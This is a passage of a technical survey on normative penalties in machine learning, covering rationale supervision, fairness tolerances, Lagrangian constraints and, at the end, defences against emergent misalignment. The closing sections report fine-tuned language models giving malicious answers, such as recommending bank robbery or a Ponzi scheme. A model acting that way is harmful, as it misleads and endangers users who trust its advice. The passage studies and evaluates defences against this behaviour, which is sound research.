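| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model without either method scored 40.1%. The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. Models trained with human regions and models trained with meaningless regions were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

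Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as a side effect of fitting the training data less well. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which weakened the learned link between question types and common answers. On an ordinary dataset, where that link also holds in the test data, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To check the explanation, they dropped the regions and added a loss that treats every answer as wrong. When the model gives the correct answer probability p, the two losses add up to −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so confidence in either direction increases the total loss. Applying this added loss to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

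The human marks did have some effect on which regions the models relied on. With HINT, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant in about 30% of cases, and with SCR in about 20%. Both figures were higher than with the meaningless regions. A designer who cares about a model's reasons may accept a normative penalty that improves them without changing accuracy, but higher accuracy is not evidence that the reasons have improved.

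Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied that such supervision can work if it requires more than agreement with human marks. Their method also trains the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be maximally uncertain without them, and to ignore changes elsewhere. They report higher accuracy than strong baselines both on data like the training set and on data whose common answers differ from those in training. Shrestha and colleagues had argued that a model that really used the picture would improve on both.

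The experiment implies a control for every normative penalty, which is to train a second model with a meaningless penalty of the same form and equal strength. For the penalties described so far, suitable versions might be:

| Normative penalty | Meaningless counterpart |
|---|---|
| Gap between two groups | Gap between two groups of the same sizes, formed at random |
| Swapped identity words | Swaps among unrelated words that are equally common |
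| Monotonicity constraints | The same number of constraints in random directions |
| Slopes on forbidden features | Slopes on features chosen at random |
| Attention to a moral lexicon | Attention to a random list of equally common words |

Koklev's test with reversed constraints comes close to the third of these, and the direction of the constraints clearly mattered in that test. Using the same λ does not make two penalties equally strong, since a penalty on features that the model hardly uses has almost no effect. It would be fairer to adjust λ until both penalties reduce training accuracy by the same amount.

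Designers need the random-penalty control just as much when they measure fairness instead of accuracy. A random penalty can narrow the gap between groups by making the classifier worse for the better-off group, so only improvement beyond what the random penalty produces can be due to the norm.

### Rationales for hate speech and moral judgement

Recent work on hate speech has returned to penalties based on human marks. A rationale, in this field, is the set of words that a person marks as the reason for a label. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, add a loss for posts labelled offensive or hateful:

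α · (1/L) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here L is the number of words, aᵢ is the attention on word i, rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked the word, and α plays the role of λ. The attention weights add up to one, so if a post has five marked words, the loss is lowest when each gets a fifth of the attention.

In tests on a dataset of about 20,000 English posts, raising α from 0 to 100 increased a score for the overlap between the network's most attended words and the human marks from 0.02 to 0.57. F1 stayed roughly level and was 68.3% at α = 10.

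A higher overlap does not show that the network relies on the marked words. The loss acts on a single attention head, one of 144 such sets of weights in this version of BERT, and the prediction can draw on all the others. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the network's confidence by 0.42, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary BERT. But when given only the highlighted words, the penalised network lost no confidence, whereas the ordinary one lost 0.06.

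Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, use the same kind of loss with words that experts marked as morally significant, and describe it as a form of normative regularisation. Their data consists of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. With a Portuguese version of BERT, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 91.1%, or about six more comments classified correctly in a test set of 700. All three measures of fairness towards groups named in the comments fell, by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

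Eilertsen and colleagues had tested their method on an earlier version of the same comments, with words marked as hateful, and F1 rose from 90.3% to 91.0%. With moral marks, it rose from 90.3% to 91.1%. The comparison is loose because the two studies trained their networks differently, but it gives no sign that moral marks improve detection more than hate marks do. Vargas and colleagues report a much higher overlap score for their method, but they measured overlap with the moral marks, while the competing score measures overlap with the hate marks.

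The marks also depend on who made them. Vargas and colleagues trained on one annotator's marks. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements Eilertsen and colleagues' method with both hard marks, where a word either counts or does not, and soft marks, where a word can count to some degree.

Fu and Rizoiu's *Less Is Moral* (2026) presents CHARM, a system that uses an eight-billion-parameter language model to detect which moral foundations a text appeals to. One component, trained on human rationales, estimates the probability that each word is part of a rationale. The system mixes these probabilities with the model's own attention weights to determine how much each word contributes to the final representation of the text. The highlighted words therefore directly affect the prediction, which Eilertsen and colleagues' single attention head does not guarantee.

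To measure what the rationales add, Fu and Rizoiu trained a version without them:

| Measure | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human marks | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Loss of confidence when highlighted words are deleted | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| F1, Reddit comments | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| F1, short moral scenarios | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| AUC, Reddit comments | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AUC, short moral scenarios | 0.89 | 0.89 |

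The second row is better evidence that the reasons changed than the overlap score, which mostly confirms that the component learned what it was trained on. The gains in prediction are less certain. AUC changed by at most 0.01 on every dataset tested, so the rationales hardly affected how well the system ranks texts. F1 also depends on the threshold for assigning a label, and there are only 132 moral scenarios.

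None of these three studies reports the irrelevant-cue control among its main experiments. Eilertsen and colleagues vary the weight of the penalty, Vargas and colleagues compare their method with ordinary training and with hate marks, and Fu and Rizoiu remove the rationales. *Morality in The Mundane* includes a random baseline, but it selects random words after training and does not replace the moral lexicon with a random one. Removing a penalty shows that it had an effect, but not whether the effect came from the human marks or from adding any extra loss. For CHARM, the missing control is to train the same component on randomly placed marks of the same length. If F1 on the Reddit comments still rose to 0.69, the rationales would not explain the gain.

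## Setting the strength of the preference

Every penalty described so far has a weight, which researchers have mostly chosen by trying several values. Depending on the weight, a penalty may halve a gap or nearly close it, as in Garg and colleagues' toxicity experiment.

A bank can use one of three methods to set how much a norm counts. It can fix the weight λ and accept whatever gap results. It can set a tolerance ε, the largest gap it will accept, and look for the model with the lowest loss within that limit. Or it can set ε and let an algorithm raise λ for as long as the gap exceeds ε.

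### A weight and a tolerance

In the earlier example with two groups of equal size, a penalty on the squared gap in scores gives a fitted gap of r/(1 + 4λ), where r is the gap in the labels. The table shows the weight λ the bank would need to keep the fitted gap to at most 0.05 in three regions with different past decisions, and what would happen if it used λ = 0.75 everywhere.

| Gap in the labels | λ needed for a gap of at most 0.05 | Fitted gap at λ = 0.75 |
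|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 1.75 | 0.10 |

A tolerance of 0.05 sets the same limit on the gap in all three regions. A penalty weight tuned in the second region, however, leaves twice the intended gap in the third. In the first, it lowers accuracy somewhat to shrink a gap that the bank was willing to accept.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the form of the penalty. If the bank penalises the plain gap instead of its square, the fitted gap is r − 2λ, and the weight for the second region is 0.075 instead of 0.75.

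*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that developers should not turn a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off just because penalties are convenient. It accepts that fixed penalties are simple, often work adequately, and suit soft preferences without a clear threshold.

### How a multiplier finds the weight

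To train under a constraint, a designer can use a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty weight that changes during training. Let L(θ) be the ordinary loss and g(θ) the gap. The Lagrangian is

L(θ) + λ(g(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the θ that makes this as small as possible and the λ that makes it as large as possible. If the gap exceeds ε, a larger λ increases the total, so the model comes under growing pressure to close the gap. If the gap is below ε, the total is largest at λ = 0, and the constraint has no effect. The procedure, called dual ascent, has five steps:

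1. Set λ to zero.
2. Train the model with the current λ.
3. Measure the violation, g − ε.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(g − ε)), where η is a step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until λ settles.

With r = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.25, the two-group example develops as follows:

| Round | λ | Fitted gap, 0.2 − 2λ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
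| 4 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Limit | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0 |

If the gap in the labels were 0.4, the same procedure with the same settings would settle at λ = 0.175. To limit gaps in favour of Group B as well, the bank would add a second constraint with its own multiplier.

The final λ also gives the rate at which the loss rises as the tolerance tightens. In this example, the loss at a tolerance of ε is (r − ε)²/4 above its minimum. Tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.04 adds about 0.0008 to the loss, which is close to λ times the change of 0.01.

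Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to neural networks in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*. They started with power grids and gas pipelines, where predictions must satisfy physical laws, then extended the method to monotonicity and equal rates of positive predictions across groups. They update the multipliers after each pass through the data instead of training to completion in step 2. In one version they measure the violation as max(0, g − ε), so a multiplier can rise but never fall.

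### When no single model solves the problem

Dual ascent works reliably when the training problem is convex, as it is for some simple models. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the multiplier may never converge.

An earlier invented example had one model with a loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.20, and another with a loss of 0.33 and a gap of 0.05. Suppose there is also a third, with a loss of 0.325 and a gap of 0.10, and the tolerance is 0.10. The third model has the lowest loss of the models within the tolerance, but no value of λ selects it. Training still switches from the first model to the second at λ = 0.2, where both have a total of 0.34 and the third has a total of 0.345. As the multiplier λ rises and falls around 0.2, training alternates between the first model, which breaks the constraint, and the second, which is stricter than necessary.

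Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) analyse this problem in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, treating training as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the multipliers. They give a simple case where every model the first player might choose violates a constraint. Their solution is to use a mixture of models. In the example above, using the first model for a third of applicants and the second for the rest gives an average gap of 0.10 and an average loss of 0.32, which is lower than the third model's loss. They prove that with *m* constraints, a mixture never needs more than *m* + 1 models. Their algorithm saves candidate models during training and then calculates the best mixture.

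If a bank uses a mixture, a random draw decides which model judges an application, so the same applicant might get a loan on one draw and not on another. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan acknowledge that this randomness is unacceptable in many real uses. They suggest averaging the models or combining them by vote, but their proof does not cover the combined model, so the gap could exceed the tolerance again.

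Their second idea addresses the surrogates that Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg found too loose. Training the model requires a smooth quantity with a slope, but updating a multiplier requires only the size of the violation. The multiplier can therefore be updated from the real rate of positive decisions while the model trains on a surrogate.

The experiment used linear models on the Adult census records and required each group's true positive rate to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table gives test results, with the two groups' rates as a percentage of the overall rate.

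| Method | Error rate | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both model and multipliers | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for model, real rates for multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With the surrogate alone, training overshot the target and lost accuracy unnecessarily. When the multipliers used real rates, the mixture of three models reached 95.0% for both groups on the training data without losing accuracy, but it fell slightly short on the test data.

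### Gaps measured in small batches

Networks usually train on small batches of cases, and each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gap. If the penalty uses the size of the gap without its sign, the noise does not cancel out across batches. Suppose a model approves exactly half of each group. In a batch with 50 people from each group, the approval rates will still differ by about 8 percentage points on average. If the batch contains 95 people from Group A and five from Group B, the average difference is about 19 points. A penalty on the absolute gap would penalize the model for a disparity that does not exist.

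The squared gap has a similar bias. If v_A and v_B are the variances of the scores within the groups, and a batch contains n_A and n_B people from each, then on average

squared gap in the batch = true squared gap + v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B

Training can reduce the last two terms by giving everyone in a group a similar score, whether or not they are creditworthy. This makes the model less useful without increasing equality.

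Estimates of the signed gap, Group A's rate minus Group B's, are correct on average, even with small batches, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. A Lagrangian that uses the signed gap therefore pushes in the right direction on average. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan make a related objection to penalties of the form max(0, g): checking whether g is positive requires a pass through the whole dataset, which defeats the purpose of training in batches.

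A designer who wants a squared penalty can estimate the gap from one batch and its slope from another. The two estimates are then independent, so their product is correct on average. Drawing equal numbers from each group also helps, because it keeps a handful of people from determining the estimate.

### A benchmark of constrained optimisers

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared several recent algorithms in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They found no existing algorithm with a convergence proof that covers constrained neural networks in general, so they tested the ones that came closest:

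- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) adds a squared penalty on the constraint to the usual multiplier term.
- SSL-ALM also holds each step near a running average of earlier parameters, and estimates the constraint and its slope from separate samples.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that lowers the loss while respecting an approximation of the constraints.
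- The switching subgradient method has no multiplier. It lowers the loss when the constraint holds and works on the constraint when it does not.

In the first experiment, a small network used 17,917 census records to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The constraint required the average loss for white and non-white people to differ by at most 0.005. For comparison, the researchers trained networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, some without a fairness term and some with a fixed penalty on differences in accuracy.

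The table shows average test results over ten runs. The last three columns give the average distance of the two groups from their midpoint, in percentage points, so the gap between the groups is twice as large. Each predictive value is the share of people given a particular prediction who actually had high incomes.

| Method | Error rate | Positive predictions | Equalised odds | Predictive values |
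|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 20.9% | 9.8 | 15.5 | 6.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 9.1 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 8.6 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| ALM | 24.4% | 5.8 | 11.4 | 22.1 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 8.3 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

SSL-ALM is arguably the best compromise, since it improved all three fairness measures and added 1.4 points to the error rate. Kliachkin and colleagues rate ALM almost as highly and say that its test results resemble its training results. But ALM's figure for predictive values rose from 5.7 in training to 22.1 in testing, far worse than with no fairness term. The switching method had the smallest loss gap but improved none of the three measures on the test data. A small difference in loss evidently does not guarantee similar decisions, so a bank that cares about approval rates should constrain them rather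 than the loss.

The benchmark also shows how sensitive the loss can be to the choice of a fixed weight. The validation loss was 0.41 at a weight of 1, 0.42 at 2, 0.54 at 3 and 0.68 at 4. A network that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, so at a weight of 4 the network had met the fairness goal by learning almost nothing. The loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 across twelve settings of ALM and SSL-ALM.

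The experiments by Kliachkin and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that constraints are easier to control than penalties. They chose a penalty weight of 3 for the main comparison because it kept violations small. But a weight of 1 gave a lower loss than any setting of ALM or SSL-ALM, and its violation of 0.010 was within the range of those methods (0.007 to 0.028). The constrained methods also have settings to choose. Stochastic Ghost was noisy and hard to tune, and the researchers found no setting at which the switching method both learned well and met the constraint.

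A second experiment used records from Virginia and five categories of marital status. Each category's loss had to stay within 0.05 of the average. Without a fairness term, three categories broke this limit. With a fixed penalty on the differences in loss, every category stayed within the limit in training, but the loss for divorced people eventually exceeded it on the test data. The three constrained methods stayed within the limit, though the researchers describe the overall performance of all four methods as comparable.

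### Constraints that fail on new applicants

A model that meets a constraint in training can break it afterwards. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, with a large sample and some technical assumptions, this happens about half the time. Training pushes the model up to the limit because a wider gap allows a lower loss. The gap in the whole population is then about as likely to be slightly above the limit as slightly below it. If there are several independent constraints, each one halves the chance of meeting them all, so four constraints hold together about one time in sixteen.

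The violations are usually small when there is plenty of data, but a bank that has promised to stay within a limit may want better odds. It can require the training gap to satisfy

gap + z × (standard error of the gap) ≤ ε

where z is 1.64 for a 95% chance of success. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants from each group and approves about half of them. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so a tolerance of 5 points in the population requires a training gap of no more than about 1.3 points. With 10,000 applicants from each group, a training gap of 3.8 points is enough.

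Xue and colleagues found a version of this margin that ordinary training algorithms can handle. It requires the constraint to hold for the training data and for every slightly reweighted version of that data. On the Adult records, unadjusted training met the constraint about half the time, as the theory predicts. Meeting it 95% of the time raised the error rate by about two percentage points.

Large networks can do worse than the theory predicts because they fit their training data too closely. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting the data into two halves. The model is trained on one half, and the multipliers are adjusted based on violations on the other. The reliability of the constraint then depends on the size of the second half and the number of constraints rather than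 the complexity of the network. The table compares this method with using all the data for both purposes, averaged over 100 runs. Violation is the largest amount by which the model broke any constraint on the test data.

| Dataset | Error, all data | Violation, all data | Error, split data | Violation, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.6% | 0.011 | 16.9% | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 0.038 | 37.8% | 0.004 |
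| Matching business records | 22.2% | 0.073 | 22.1% | 0.072 |

Splitting the data greatly reduced the violation on COMPAS, but the model had only half as many cases to learn from, and its error rate rose by 2.5 points. Splitting made no difference on the business records. COMPAS also illustrates Zietlow and colleagues' warning about networks that fit their training data closely. Even without a constraint, the network's violation was only 0.004 on the training data but 0.046 on the test data. A multiplier adjusted using only the training data would therefore have had almost no violation to correct.

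Two papers refine the theory. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) derives two conditions under which a gap measured in training carries over to the population. The model must not adapt too closely to its training sample, and no group may make up a vanishingly small share of the population. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) provides upper limits on unfairness in new cases for both mixtures of models and single models. The limits for single models matter to a bank that cannot pick a model at random for each applicant.

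Two other papers study corrections made after training. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026), the expected violation of the fairness constraint shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people. The correction needs no labels, and this bound holds no matter how poor the original model is.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports eight evaluations in different fields. Corrections narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 5 points. The other five large gaps also narrowed when the researchers either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on held-out data. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, and these corrections were applied after training, not as training penalties.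 Still, the result is a reason to prefer a tolerance, which doesn't change a model whose gap is already small.

### Who should choose the number

Xue and colleagues describe ε as "a practitioner's tolerance for fairness violations", and in most experiments the practitioner does choose it. But choosing how unequal a bank's decisions may be means deciding how to treat people, and knowing how to train a network does not qualify anyone to decide that.

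The law sometimes supplies a number, and the usual example is the 80% rule published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The gap this rule allows depends on the selection rate. If a firm selects 50% of the better-off group, the rule allows a gap of 10 points, but if it selects 20%, the rule allows only 4, so no single value of ε represents the rule. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan add that such a rule concerns actual decisions, so a firm cannot comply by meeting it on a smooth surrogate. A legal limit also leaves open how sure a firm must be of staying within it, and requiring a 95% chance rather than a 50% chance can reduce accuracy somewhat.

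Where the law doesn't set a tolerance, the people affected have a claim to a say in choosing it. The regulators and civil rights organisations that Dwork and colleagues wanted to involve in judging similarity could also propose a tolerance. Applicants who know no machine learning can sensibly debate whether approval rates may differ by five percentage points, but not whether λ should be 0.75 or 1.75. They would also need to see each group's approval and error rates, since a model can meet a tight tolerance by treating everyone worse.

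A bank can inform that argument by publishing a trade-off curve, which shows the lowest loss its classifier can achieve at each tolerance. Kliachkin and colleagues mention OxonFair, a toolkit that computes such curves for large models. In the two-group example, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 15 adds 0.0006 to the loss, while closing the last 5 points adds 0.0044, about seven times as much. People who want the gap eliminated and people who would stop at 5 points can then at least agree on how much the loss rises between those two choices.

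The bank still has to choose a point on the curve, and the curve can be misleading. Biased labels can make the loss from a tighter tolerance look larger than it is, so the bank should measure that loss against actual repayments where it has them. It should also check the chosen model on data not used to draw the curve, because the best result among many is probably partly due to luck.

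## Penalties that hold a language model near an aligned one

A bank can set a tolerance for its approval gap because it can compute the gap. Developers have no similar formula for much of what they want from a language model, such as honesty or care with a distressed user. But if they already have a model that behaves acceptably, they can penalise a new model for departing from it.

A language model is a classifier with tens of thousands of categories. Its input is the text so far, and its label is the next word. Fine-tuning continues this supervised learning on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with an answer. Every word of the answer is a label, and training minimises the average log loss over those words.

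The model as it stood before fine-tuning usually serves as the reference model. When training uses rewards instead of labels, the reference model is a prior in a fairly literal sense. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the reference model approximates a Bayesian update. Let π₀(x) be the reference model's probability of writing text x, r(x) the reward and β the penalty weight. The ideal result, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes it, is

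π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Ganchev and colleagues' corrected distribution over loan decisions has the same form. The formula does not apply exactly to supervised fine-tuning, but the reference model has a similar role there.

Nobody has to write this normative prior down. The reference model's behavior comes from its pretraining and later safety training, and the penalty discourages changes to any of it, good or bad. If the reference model tailors its answers to a user's race, the penalty will hinder training that would correct this.

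### Emergent misalignment

Interest in such penalties grew after Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not cause this effect.

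Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and found that fine-tuning on bad advice also produces it. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions selected afterwards, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code showed it in both runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that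 scores also shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

### Measuring the distance from the reference model

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested two penalties on distance from a reference model. One uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word. If the new model gives word w a probability q(w) and the reference model gives it p(w), the divergence is

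KL = Σ q(w) ln [ q(w) / p(w) ]

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to scuba dive without training, and the answer can begin with only one of three words. The table compares the reference model with two invented fine-tuned models.

| First word | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Perhaps | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

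For Model 1, the sum is 0.60 ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.39 ln(0.39/0.09) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01) = −0.24 + 0.57 + 0 = 0.33. Both models moved 0.30 of probability away from "No", but Model 2 has a much larger divergence because it moved that probability to a word that was very unlikely under the reference model.

The training objective is the log loss plus λ times the average divergence. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Switching off the add-on recovers the reference model, so the penalty needs little extra memory.

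The other penalty, LDIFS, compares the models' activations, which make up their internal representations:

R = ‖a(θ) − a(θ₀)‖²

Here a(θ) lists the activations at every fifth layer for every word, and θ₀ stands for the reference model's parameters. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced LDIFS in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* to stop an image model from forgetting other concepts while it learned a new task. They found that penalising changes in activations worked much better than penalising changes in weights, because activations capture more of how a model responds to its inputs. Preserving only the last layer's activations was not effective.

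Kaczér and colleagues compute both penalties on the fine-tuning examples, so neither compares the models on the unrelated questions where emergent misalignment appears. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a reason this could still work. In *RL's Razor*, they found that how much earlier knowledge and skill a model loses depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task.

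### Steering, prompts and safe examples

Kaczér and colleagues compared the penalties with several other ways of keeping a model aligned during fine-tuning.

Persona-vector steering computes an "evil" vector, which is the average difference between the reference model's activations when prompted to be evil and when prompted to be helpful. It adds a multiple α of this vector to the model's activations only during training. Because this already shifts the activations towards evil, fitting the bad examples requires less change to the weights in that direction.

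Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction. Developers start every training example by telling the model to be an evil, malicious assistant, and they leave this instruction out when they use the model.

Interleaving mixes ordinary safe requests and answers into the fine-tuning data. Like augmentation with swapped identity words, it changes the examples and leaves the loss alone. Kaczér and colleagues either drew the safe examples at random from a public collection or chose those that best separate misaligned models from aligned ones. They score each example by

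s = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant. If the misaligned models have a loss of 1.5 per word and the aligned model 1.0, the score is about 0.5. Kaczér and colleagues call this difference a perplexity gap, since perplexity is the exponential of the loss per word. They produced the misaligned models by fine-tuning on other harmful datasets than the one under test. They also filtered out refusals, which scored highly but made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent.

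### Results on four harmful datasets

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on four datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Each training run used 5,400 examples.

Kaczér and colleagues then asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

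They also checked whether the model still gave harmful answers in the domain it had trained on. They treated a high rate as a success, because the harmful answers stand in for any narrow behaviour a customer wants the model to learn.

The first four numeric columns of the table show the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The last two show averages over the four datasets, with incoherence measured on the unrelated questions.

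| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent | Misaligned in trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS, λ = 1 | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector, α = 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
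| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| 5% random safe data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| 5% selected safe data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty cut emergent misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset and produced the fewest incoherent answers, but it removed almost half of the behaviour the training was meant to teach. Selected safe data reduced misalignment slightly more and left that behaviour intact.

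LDIFS had almost no effect at any of the five weights tested, from 0.01 to 1. It did not impede learning either, so the penalty may have been too weak. The experiment does not show what a much larger weight would do.

The weight of the KL penalty made a large difference. These figures are again averages over the four datasets:

| λ | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Misaligned in trained domain |
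|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

For insecure code alone, λ = 0.03 would have been a good choice, since it reduced misalignment on unrelated questions from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely affected the code. At the same weight, the three advice datasets still produced misalignment rates of 10% to 18%. A provider that fixes one weight for all its customers therefore has the same problem as the bank that used one λ in three regions.

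Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, the paper reports both 2.2% and 3.0% for the KL penalty on legal advice at λ = 0.1.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected safe data is the best method overall, but their results for a model with 32 billion parameters support this less clearly. With no defence, an average of 30.3% of that model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The KL penalty reduced this to 2.8%, while a 5% share of selected safe data reduced it only to 4.5%. Raising the share to 20% lowered the rate to 0.8%, and the model still learned nearly all of the narrow behaviour.

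It is also unclear how much selecting data by the perplexity gap helped. In the larger model, 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training with 5% random safe data, compared with 11.3% when the data was selected by the gap without the refusal filter. Kaczér and colleagues did not apply the filter to random data, so they could not separate the effect of the filter from that of selection. Selection more clearly improved coherence in the smaller model. When the researchers added 50% more data, 26% of answers were incoherent with random examples, 17% with selected ones and 13% with selected and filtered ones.

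### Harmless tasks that need a large change

A provider also needs its customers' harmless training to work. Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so the correct answer to "4 + 2" is 8. They also tested school mathematics problems and questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. For the mathematics, they trained a three-billion-parameter model with rewards instead of labels.

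| Method | Normal arithmetic | + and × swapped | All four symbols changed | Faroese questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% |
| No defence | 37.0% | 30.0% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29.4% | 37.7% | 39.5% | – |
| Persona vector | 36.8% | 34.9% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.9% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
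| 5% random safe data | 35.9% | 28.5% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected safe data | 37.1% | 36.1% | 38.5% | 40.3% | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the changed symbols. The penalty cannot treat this task differently from harmful training because its formula depends only on probabilities, not on whether a change is dangerous or useful. Suppose the reference model completes "4 + 2 =" with 6 at a probability of 0.90, 7 at 0.09 and 8 at 0.01. Moving 0.30 of probability from 6 to 8 gives a divergence of 0.82, the same as moving it from "No" to "Yes" in the three-word example about scuba diving.

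The penalty did not stop the model from learning the Faroese task, although the model had scored zero on it before training. One possible reason is that the answers are phrases from the passage, to which the reference model may already assign fairly high probability. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would block learning in real use. In the mathematics experiment, a penalty weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy by three percentage points, but a weight of 1 left accuracy at 61.3%, lower than before training.

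Persona-vector steering failed badly on the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model can be rewarded only for good answers it produces itself, and adding the evil vector may have kept it from producing them.

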